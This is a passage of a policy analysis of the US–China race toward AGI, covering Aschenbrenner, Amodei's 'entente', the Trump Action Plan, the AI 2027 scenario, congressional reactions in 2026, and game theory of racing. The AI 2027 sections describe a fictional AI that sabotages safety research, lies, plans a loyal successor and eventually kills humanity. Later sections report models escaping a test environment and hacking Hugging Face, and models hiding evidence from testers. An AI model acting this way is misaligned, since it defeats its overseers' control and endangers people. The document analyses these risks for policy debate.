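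Buchanan became the best-known witness in March 2025, when Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed him under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan had left government by then and was speaking for himself. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he expected transformative AI before the end of the decade and had been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take it more seriously, which suggests that the headline overstated the government's certainty. The article also raises the question of what taking AGI seriously would mean in practice, which much of the discussion that year left unanswered.

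In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan divides the competition with China into three contests: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them in defence and intelligence. The British and French invented the tank during the First World War, but the Germans worked out how to use it, and he fears that America will repeat Britain and France's mistake with AI. He says a lead in computing power gives the country time, but is useless if the government wastes that time. He would never advise a country "to bank its entire future on superintelligence". His view is very different from Aschenbrenner's, which is that the first country to build superintelligence has won.

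Buchanan also discloses that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies, and Chhabra went on to run national-security policy at Anthropic. Both held their views on computing power before they took these jobs. But it has become hard to find an expert who can describe what the companies told the government and has no connection with them.

### The entente and the companies' advice

In October 2024 Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Most of it is about curing diseases and ending poverty, but one part proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply chains, build AI quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported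 it. Amodei hoped that even its opponents would eventually find it better to accept the terms than to keep fighting. Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement with China works in much the same way.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against racing to AGI, replied that month in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He attributes the term "entente" to RAND as well as Amodei, and says the strategy was gaining support among national-security, AI-safety and technology people, some of whom privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". He considered it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American interests. As an opponent, he had no reason to understate its popularity, but his account fits other signs of contact between these groups. In November, a conference in Berkeley called The Curve brought together AI researchers and national-security people. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*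 discusses the conference alongside the news that Anthropic and Meta were starting to work with the American military.

Some speakers urged defence audiences to beat China, but in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the enemy is a superintelligence that has escaped human control. The speaker argues that it could not be defeated by an army or bound by a treaty, so the United States needs "complete mobilization" beforehand. Both arguments could therefore reach the Pentagon in military terms, although they have opposite implications for how fast to build AI.

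Critics on the left objected to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and Current Affairs called his view of international relations shockingly simplistic. He partly addressed this criticism in a 2026 essay, writing that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

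In early 2025, the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, giving the companies a formal opportunity to put their case. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March with proposals to strengthen America's "dominance and leadership" in AI. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic gave a date, saying it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can do any digital work a person can. The company asked for tighter chip controls, better security at AI laboratories, government testing of models for national-security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

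OpenAI answered a week later. It too presented AI as a contest with the Chinese Communist Party, and it argued that the American lead was narrow, citing the strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. It concluded that the federal government should shield AI companies from differing state laws and protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted material, both of which would suit its business. OpenAI wrote that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American ones could not.

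Both companies would have wanted cheap electricity and government customers even if China had had no AI industry, but the national-security argument gave them a better reason to ask. *The AGI Mythology*, published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, goes further. It describes the government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of a race to AGI, willing to push American firms ahead with money, executive power and a lack of regulation. That overstates Biden's support for the companies, since Nvidia opposed his export controls, but it describes much of what happened next.

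### What the Trump administration took up

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office. On 11 February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and warned other countries against excessive regulation and deals with authoritarian governments. Vance wanted the United States to win the competition to build an AI industry. He also said AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them, which someone who expected AGI within two years could hardly have promised.

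On 23 July the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The table compares the plan with what Aschenbrenner had wanted.

| Aschenbrenner's proposal | The administration's policy in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Build computing clusters and power plants at home, fast | Adopted: quicker permits for data centres, chip factories and power |
| Keep the best chips from China | Adopted on paper, but that month the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China |
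| Guard the laboratories like military sites | In part: agencies would help companies protect themselves against hackers and insiders |
| Bring allies into a joint effort | In part: allies would buy American AI |
| Put the development of superintelligence under government direction | Left out |

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor closely involved in Trump's transition, told Sullivan that a national security adviser should care whether the world's AI applications ran "on American rails". Sullivan thought this a fair point and repeated it to Axios in January. Selling American AI abroad then became a main part of Trump's plan. Andreessen had the access to get the idea into the plan, but many others were making the same case.

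Anthropic also claimed some influence, writing in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its March submission. That overlap is weak evidence of influence, because most of the industry had asked for the same things. Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure, government use of AI and safety testing, but still wanted strict export controls and rules requiring developers to be open about their work. Sullivan saw a bipartisan consensus in much of the plan and praised its section on biological risks. His main worry was the gap between the plan's promise to deny China advanced computing power and the decision on the H20.

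RAND researchers Mazarr and Agachi (2025) thought the plan fell short of a national strategy. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes it as a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI. They argue that a national strategy would also have to deal with AI's effects on the economy, the government, education and the armed forces, which few people were working on. They expect AI to sort countries into winners and losers, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. They set out six model strategies for the government to consider, and several steps that would make sense under any of them.

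On 24 November 2025, a week after their paper appeared, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to train models that help researchers in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The mission does not set out to build AGI, though the Manhattan Project comparison makes it easy to confuse with the Commission's proposal of a year earlier.

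Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*, reported that representatives of 24 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia, met officials at the White House on 18 December and signed memorandums of understanding to support the mission. Such memorandums are usually statements of intent. At the end of 2025 the leading laboratories were still competitors and had not merged into the national project that Aschenbrenner predicted. The government was one of their customers.

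## What did AI 2027 say, and how did policymakers take it?

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before, partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's draft to make it more fun to read. In one of the story's two endings, the United States keeps racing China and AI kills everyone. In the other, the leading American company stops to fix its AI, and people stay in control.

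### The story up to September 2027

AI 2027 calls the leading American company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to help with AI research. The scenario measures their effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | Model | Multiplier | Ability |
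|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Codes well, but needs careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as top experts |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Better than the best human programmers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Does most of the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Better than any human at AI research |

In AI 2027, the speed of AI research grows much more slowly than the AI workforce. In March 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. They make research only four times as fast, because experiments still take time and each extra programmer adds less. This multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of normal AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI improve about five times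 as fast overall.

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. The Communist Party merges the country's AI research and starts building a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese spies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, so the leadership has to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model behind stronger defences. It waits, and takes Agent-2 in February 2027. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy about 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers and finish in under two hours.

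The theft keeps China in the race but does not put it ahead. By August OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power and a multiplier of 25, against DeepCent's 10. DeepCent is only two months behind, which frightens Washington.

The American government gets involved gradually. In February the president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but his advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. After the theft he adds soldiers and intelligence officers to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut its new data centre off from outside networks. By May the government requires security clearances, and OpenBrain pushes out employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk to the press. In August the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Diplomats also consider an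 arms-control treaty. China wants one because it expects to lose, but its overtures fail.

### The vote and the two endings

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. This left Agent-4 with the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself. One clue comes from adding random noise to copies of the model. This should make the copies worse at everything, but they get better at some safety work, which suggests that the noise disrupted an attempt at sabotage.

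The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Company leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead and control of the future. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up a joint committee with the company to decide what to do.

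In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is very good at office politics and soon advises most of the government. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, whose experts have warned him about misaligned AI, offers major concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. In 2028 each side's AI systems tell its generals that the other side is building terrible new weapons. In 2029 the AI systems negotiate a peace under which a single new AI replaces them. The new AI serves the interests of the systems it replaced rather than those of either country. In 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

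In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is 6–4 in favor of slowing down. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and catches the copies telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and the United States loses its lead.

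OpenBrain recovers the lead because it has more chips. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him direct private industry in the national interest, to close five rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By April 2028, OpenBrain has a superintelligence that seems to be safe. DeepCent's AI is not safe and secretly betrays China in a deal with OpenBrain's. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials now has more power than any government in history.

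Even in this ending, the United States never stops racing for long. In February 2028 the president turns down a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose". Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote this ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from such a bad starting point. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not recommend this ending as a plan.

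### A different lesson from the same mechanism

AI 2027 shares most of Aschenbrenner's mechanism, including automated researchers in about 2027, an intelligence explosion lasting months, theft by China and a government that slowly takes charge. But Aschenbrenner thought that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe. In the scenario's race ending, the Americans refuse to stop in October because China is close behind, and refuse again in November because they are pulling ahead. Aschenbrenner also expected China to accept a settlement once it was clearly losing. In the scenario, China offers one at that point, but the Americans no longer want it.

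This is fiction, so it cannot show that a real president would make the same choice, only how a leader might fail to use its lead for safety. The slowdown ending gives Aschenbrenner's side some support, because OpenBrain can pause only because it has a much larger supply of chips. If the two countries had had equal computing power, the United States might have lost the race by pausing.

The lesson also depends on Agent-4 being misaligned, and the team admits it is very uncertain what goals such an AI would have. In the story, Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in long lists of numbers that people cannot read. The team concedes that if the AI that automates research still thinks in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the outlook will be better.

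### What the dates rested on

The team based the events of 2025 and 2026 on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based war games, and collected comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record. In a shorter scenario written in 2021, he anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports.

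AI 2027 forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding job at a leading AI company better and more cheaply than the best engineer there. The forecast started from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting shorter, by March 2027 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person years. For each later milestone, AI 2027 estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it, then shortened that time to allow for AI's help. It estimated that the progress it described for 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

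The most damaging criticism was of the accelerating curve. In one version of the team's model, each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many fit into 40 months, so it hardly matters how good AI is at the start. The table shows how long AI would need to become capable of tasks that take a person about four working years.

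| Length of task AI can do at the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 months | 52 months |
| 3.5 seconds | 36 months | 92 months |

With the accelerating curve, a thousandfold difference in starting ability moves the forecast date by only about half a year. The forecast therefore depended much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on anything METR had measured. The team argued that an AI as capable as a person would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. This is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it does not show that it has begun or how strong it is.

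The AI 2027 team accepted some of the criticism. In July 2025 they revised the model, which moved its median date back by a year and a half. In November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030. In December they replaced a graph on the website because they had drawn the original curve incorrectly. The title made the forecast sound more confident than it was, and busy officials may not have read much beyond it. By November 2026 the group again expected full automation of AI research in 2027.

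Other readers thought that physical and practical bottlenecks would slow everything down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo answered every question about bottlenecks by saying that the model already included them, and that progress would be even faster without them. The model does include them, as the modest multiplier for Agent-3 shows, but their size is the team's own estimate. The estimates for factories are bolder. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts converting a tenth of America's car plants in February 2028, and production is on course for a million robots a month by the middle of the year. The team accepts that no industry has converted so fast before, but expects superintelligent managers to make it possible by guiding every worker by phone.

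Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a different objection in July 2025. He argued that the leading AI in the story gains powerful new means of attack while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In the story, medicine has cured most diseases by 2029, yet a few germs kill nearly everybody a year later.

### Readers in government

The best evidence that the scenario reached the top of the government comes from two episodes of a *New York Times* podcast. On 15 May, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later, the podcast released his interview with Vice President Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be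 getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

Vance treated a pause as a serious question that he could not answer, only three months after telling the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about safety. One could still call his response a failure for Kokotajlo, since Vance had read a story about the dangers of racing China and thought first of losing to China. There is no sign that the reading changed what Vance did, and the administration's plan that July was called *Winning the Race*. He sounded wary of AI again in September 2026, when he saw "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of it, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He was talking about people treating AI as a person, which has little to do with an intelligence explosion.

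The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed superintelligence at length in a hearing on 25 June 2025, published as *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, made an argument similar to Aschenbrenner's, that the United States should pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century.

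Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, told the committee that there were two races. One was the contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted the United States to win. The other was a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of AI, and suggested limited talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on a bill to require AGI to obey the law and share human values.

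The witnesses disagreed about whether safety would slow the country down. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, said he had seen no trade-off between safety and speed so far, because safety attracts customers to AI as it does to cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, thought too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" slow development, and suspected nobody in China was having the same conversation.

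Much of this resembles *AI 2027*, but Torres and Krishnamoorthi did not mention it, and no witness mentioned it in his opening statement. Clark's dates were the ones Anthropic had given the White House in March, before *AI 2027* came out. Members of Congress could have got the same ideas from company executives, the Commission that had called for a Manhattan Project, or one another.

Evidence from inside the Pentagon is no stronger. Congress used its annual defence act to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. According to Lawfare, the committee's job includes forecasting AI and planning for AGI. The similarity between its name and that of the AI Futures Project is not evidence of a connection. The tabletop exercises are also weak evidence. The ones that informed the scenario took place before publication, and officials' presence at a game would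 show only that they had heard the argument.

### The alarm of September 2026

In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to a summary of their letter by the think tank IFP, they claimed that full automation was close and would be seriously dangerous, and that governments should have a way to control its speed. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, connected to the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

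Congress hardly reacted at first. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) reported on 4 September that several members had asked for hearings but no committee seemed to be planning one. The Senate was in recess, and members were busy with the budget, a war with Iran and the midterm elections. Still, some members knew of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Representative Sam Liccardo used the phrase and warned that one could end in a "dystopian tyranny of AI agents".

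Four days later Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Their proposals ranged from a compulsory off switch to a ban on superintelligence. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

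Coxon's claim was less detailed than anything in Kokotajlo's scenario, but Congress took more notice of it. It came from someone who had just given up a stake in the company, his colleagues confirmed it under their own names, and the Hugging Face attack had already made the danger less hypothetical.

Republican leaders were unmoved. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson's argument is much the same as the one that wins the vote in AI 2027's race ending. It may still be right, since the United States does lose its lead in the other ending when OpenBrain pauses. But the employees' letter had asked for international coordination,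 and a warning about the United States slowing down alone only partly answers that request.

Other lawmakers had reasons that did not involve China. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted AI to flourish and asked for careful policymaking. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Some members disliked the idea of a select committee on AI because it might take work from existing committees. The anonymous Democrat supported it because somebody else's staff would then have to learn about AI.

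Kokotajlo himself testified on 30 September before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management led by the Republican Josh Hawley. In his opening statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028. He also feared that people would soon be unable to tell whether an AI was misaligned. Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, their reasoning is getting harder to read, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide evidence of what they have done.

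He recommended that the companies be much more open. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and had only six days on site to do it. He also recommended moving computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for it, and suggested that a cut to 10%, for example, would slow the race while leaving more for customers and safety work. If the companies' research computing grows by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed for training, a fivefold cut would set them back by about 17 months. That delay would be useful, but growth would then continue from the lower level unless the government kept the limit in place.

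Kokotajlo did not mention China in this statement, although it is central to the plot of his scenario. The race he described to the senators was between OpenAI and Anthropic. This made his proposal simpler, since Congress can regulate American companies without a treaty, but it left Johnson's objection unanswered. If China is only a few months behind, a 17-month delay could put it ahead.

The proposals that followed were mostly about how Congress should study the problem. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, called for a bipartisan commission like the 9/11 Commission, with members from inside and outside government. She argued that when the loudest warnings about a technology come from the people building it, there should be no more debate over whether the government should act. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning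 Center for American Progress, proposed a committee drawn from both houses. It singled out automated AI research as a potential threat to the world, urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Responsibility for AI is also scattered among committees that rarely work together. A joint committee would get round this, but the existing committees would first have to agree to give up some of their responsibility.

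## Is it wise for the United States to race?

Racing means trying to reach superintelligence before anyone else and accepting extra danger to get there sooner. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, distinguish it from keeping a general technological lead over China, which they thought was still the dominant aim in American politics at the end of 2024. A government can protect a lead with chip controls, research money and better security, without trying to build superintelligence. People who talk about "the AI race" often mean both, so an argument for keeping a lead can be mistaken for an argument for racing.

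### The case for racing

The case for racing starts from the belief that a rival will not stop. If American companies paused, Chinese ones could carry on, perhaps in secret. Some opponents of racing accept part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and they fear a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it seems better for a careful developer to build it first.

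Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but one of their examples shows how a sensible government could choose it. Suppose American leaders are close to building superintelligence and see a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider as bad as losing control themselves, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes the 20% is fixed. If better security, chip controls or an agreement brought that chance below 10%, the leaders should wait.

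Supporters of racing also care who wins. In *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (2026) compares Chinese AI to Sputnik and objects that China lacks American freedoms and values. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States stays a liberal democracy.

Aschenbrenner added that a wide lead leaves room for safety, because the leader can pause and still be first. This is the most attractive part of the case for racing, because it appeals to people who fear AI more than they fear China. But the easiest ways to widen a lead are guarding secrets and restricting chips, which slow the rival down without requiring the leader to hurry. Hurrying widens the lead only if the rival cannot copy the results, and Aschenbrenner thought the American laboratories were leaking secrets badly.

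### One national project

Aschenbrenner wanted a single national project partly because competition among American companies could use up a lead over China. Such a project could pool the chips, guard them properly and stop when necessary.

It would also take some very large decisions away from chief executives. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic can each decide to release a model that others might eventually misuse to harm millions of people.

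Her comparison is also a reason to be wary of a national project. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, some members of Congress want to limit it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to approve their use. A government AI project that copied the American nuclear system would still leave the decision to one person, a politician instead of an executive.

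Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI strong enough to defeat any foreign army would give the people who control it the same advantage over everyone at home, making a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, so a superintelligence would have to be able to refuse one too, and somebody would have to decide which principles outrank its operators' instructions. A secret crash programme leaves little time for that decision and gives the public no role in it. Fearon, in the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites a related warning that the leader of an AI project or a head of state could create an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person.

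Leaving the companies alone may not be safer, because a company with a superintelligence could also overthrow the government. Several companies of roughly equal strength might check one another, but they would also push one another to move faster, so the choice is partly between the dangers of rushing and the dangers of having a single owner. A central project would also give an enemy a single target to destroy.

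### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of those who support racing, for the sake of argument, and ask what follows. One is that the first state with superintelligence could overpower any other, including a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

A rival that believed resistance would be useless once the United States had superintelligence would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It would have good reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. It might use hackers or conventional missiles and hope that the United States would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. In one war game about such a race, the runner-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

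The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the electricity use, building work and researchers' movements would reveal it. A rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race were very close, and then the United States would lack the safety margin that was supposed to justify racing. If China can steal the results, American spending speeds up China as well, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

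The same premises make losing control more likely. Slow progress would give other countries time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. That would leave little time to check whether the methods of controlling it still work. Losing control would also have the worst possible consequences, because the AI is assumed to be stronger than every army. Katzke and Futerman see war, loss of control and concentrated power as three barriers that a state must get past to win. Even with an 80% chance of getting past each, it would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all three.

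The argument's weakest point is that it treats a rival's beliefs as certain. It takes a much higher chance of a decisive advantage to justify attacking a nuclear power than to justify a research programme. A Chinese leader who put that chance at one in ten might well fund a programme, but would be reckless to bomb American data centres. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that still looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger of attack may therefore stay low for years and then rise very quickly.

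A racing country could also try to make an attack less appealing. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests protecting or hiding the sites so that an attack would fail, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival through openness or shared technology. These measures partly conflict, because hiding sites makes it harder to reassure the rival. It is also hard to threaten retaliation for sabotage that the attacker can deny.

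Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could agree not to build superintelligence and verify each other's compliance, because the project would need huge data centres and would look different from civilian AI. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make this harder. Another difficulty by 2026 was that the companies closest to automating AI research were also selling AI to the public, using much the same chips. Katzke and Futerman borrow their theory of when inspections work from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. In their own chapter for the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Volpe find traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI because AGI's civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

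### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call the dangers of racing a triple risk of defeat, war and loss of control. They give more weight to defeat than Katzke and Futerman do. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They think China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. If they are right, the United States could turn China into a competitor by racing and then lose to it.

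They also ask what Aschenbrenner expected to happen after the United States had gained a healthy lead. China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind. The United States would then have to frighten it into accepting a safety regime, or else disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. American leaders would also have to want such a regime, and the authors see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence is properly aligned. A lead could still bring safety, but the United States would have to get a great deal right after gaining one.

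The risk of defeat depends heavily on China's real intentions, and public statements are poor evidence about a secret programme. The argument also assumes that careful development is slower. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Congress in 2025 that he had seen no such trade-off so far, though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

Their most practical proposal is to share research on AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even a government determined to win could share such research.

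### The race as a game

A simple game shows how much the case for racing depends on the risk of catastrophe. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100, losing −100, and a catastrophe that ruins both −1,000 to each. If both hold back, each gets 0. Barring a catastrophe, a country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time.

Suppose one country races alone and has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, it gets 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, while the other country gets 0.95 × (−100) − 0.05 × 1,000 = −145. If both race and the risk rises to 10%, the expected gains from winning and losses from losing cancel out, leaving each country with an average of 0.10 × (−1,000) = −100. The table also gives the results for higher risks.

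| What the countries do | Risk of 5% alone, 10% together | Risk of 15% alone, 20% together |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one races | 45 for the racer, −145 for the other | −65 for the racer, −235 for the other |
| Both race | −100 each | −200 each |

At the lower risks, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. It gives 45 instead of 0 if the other country holds back, and −100 instead of −145 if the other country races. So both race and get −100, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which dates from the 1950s at RAND, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the original story, two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

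At the higher risks, a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, because racing alone is worth −65. If it expects the rival to race, it will still race, since racing is then worth −200 and holding back −235. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will stay. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and think it describes the real situation.

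They write as though any non-negligible risk would make both countries prefer restraint. In this game, the risk has to be more than one in eleven, or about 9%, for a country racing alone. A government could therefore believe it had a 5% chance of destroying itself and everyone else and still find racing in its interest.

In a stag hunt, lasting restraint depends on trust. With the higher risks in the table, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 35% likely to do the same. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections need not be perfect. But the threshold is 35% only if losing the race is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. If a government considers them equally bad, as in Katzke and Futerman's own example of the 10% and 20% risks, it must be at least 87% confident that its rival will hold back, which would require very good inspections.

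People have disagreed sharply about this comparison before. The physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote from *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

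The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and it takes only one optimistic government to start a race. Suppose American leaders believe the lower figures in the table and Chinese leaders believe the higher ones. The Americans will race whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer mutual restraint, but they will race too if they expect the Americans to.

If safety research lowers the risks in this game from the higher figures to the lower ones, countries that were going to race anyway are better off, at −100 instead of −200. But countries that were holding back now have a reason to race, and they fall from 0 to −100. Sharing safety research still makes sense if a race is already under way, but it makes an agreement to hold back harder to keep.

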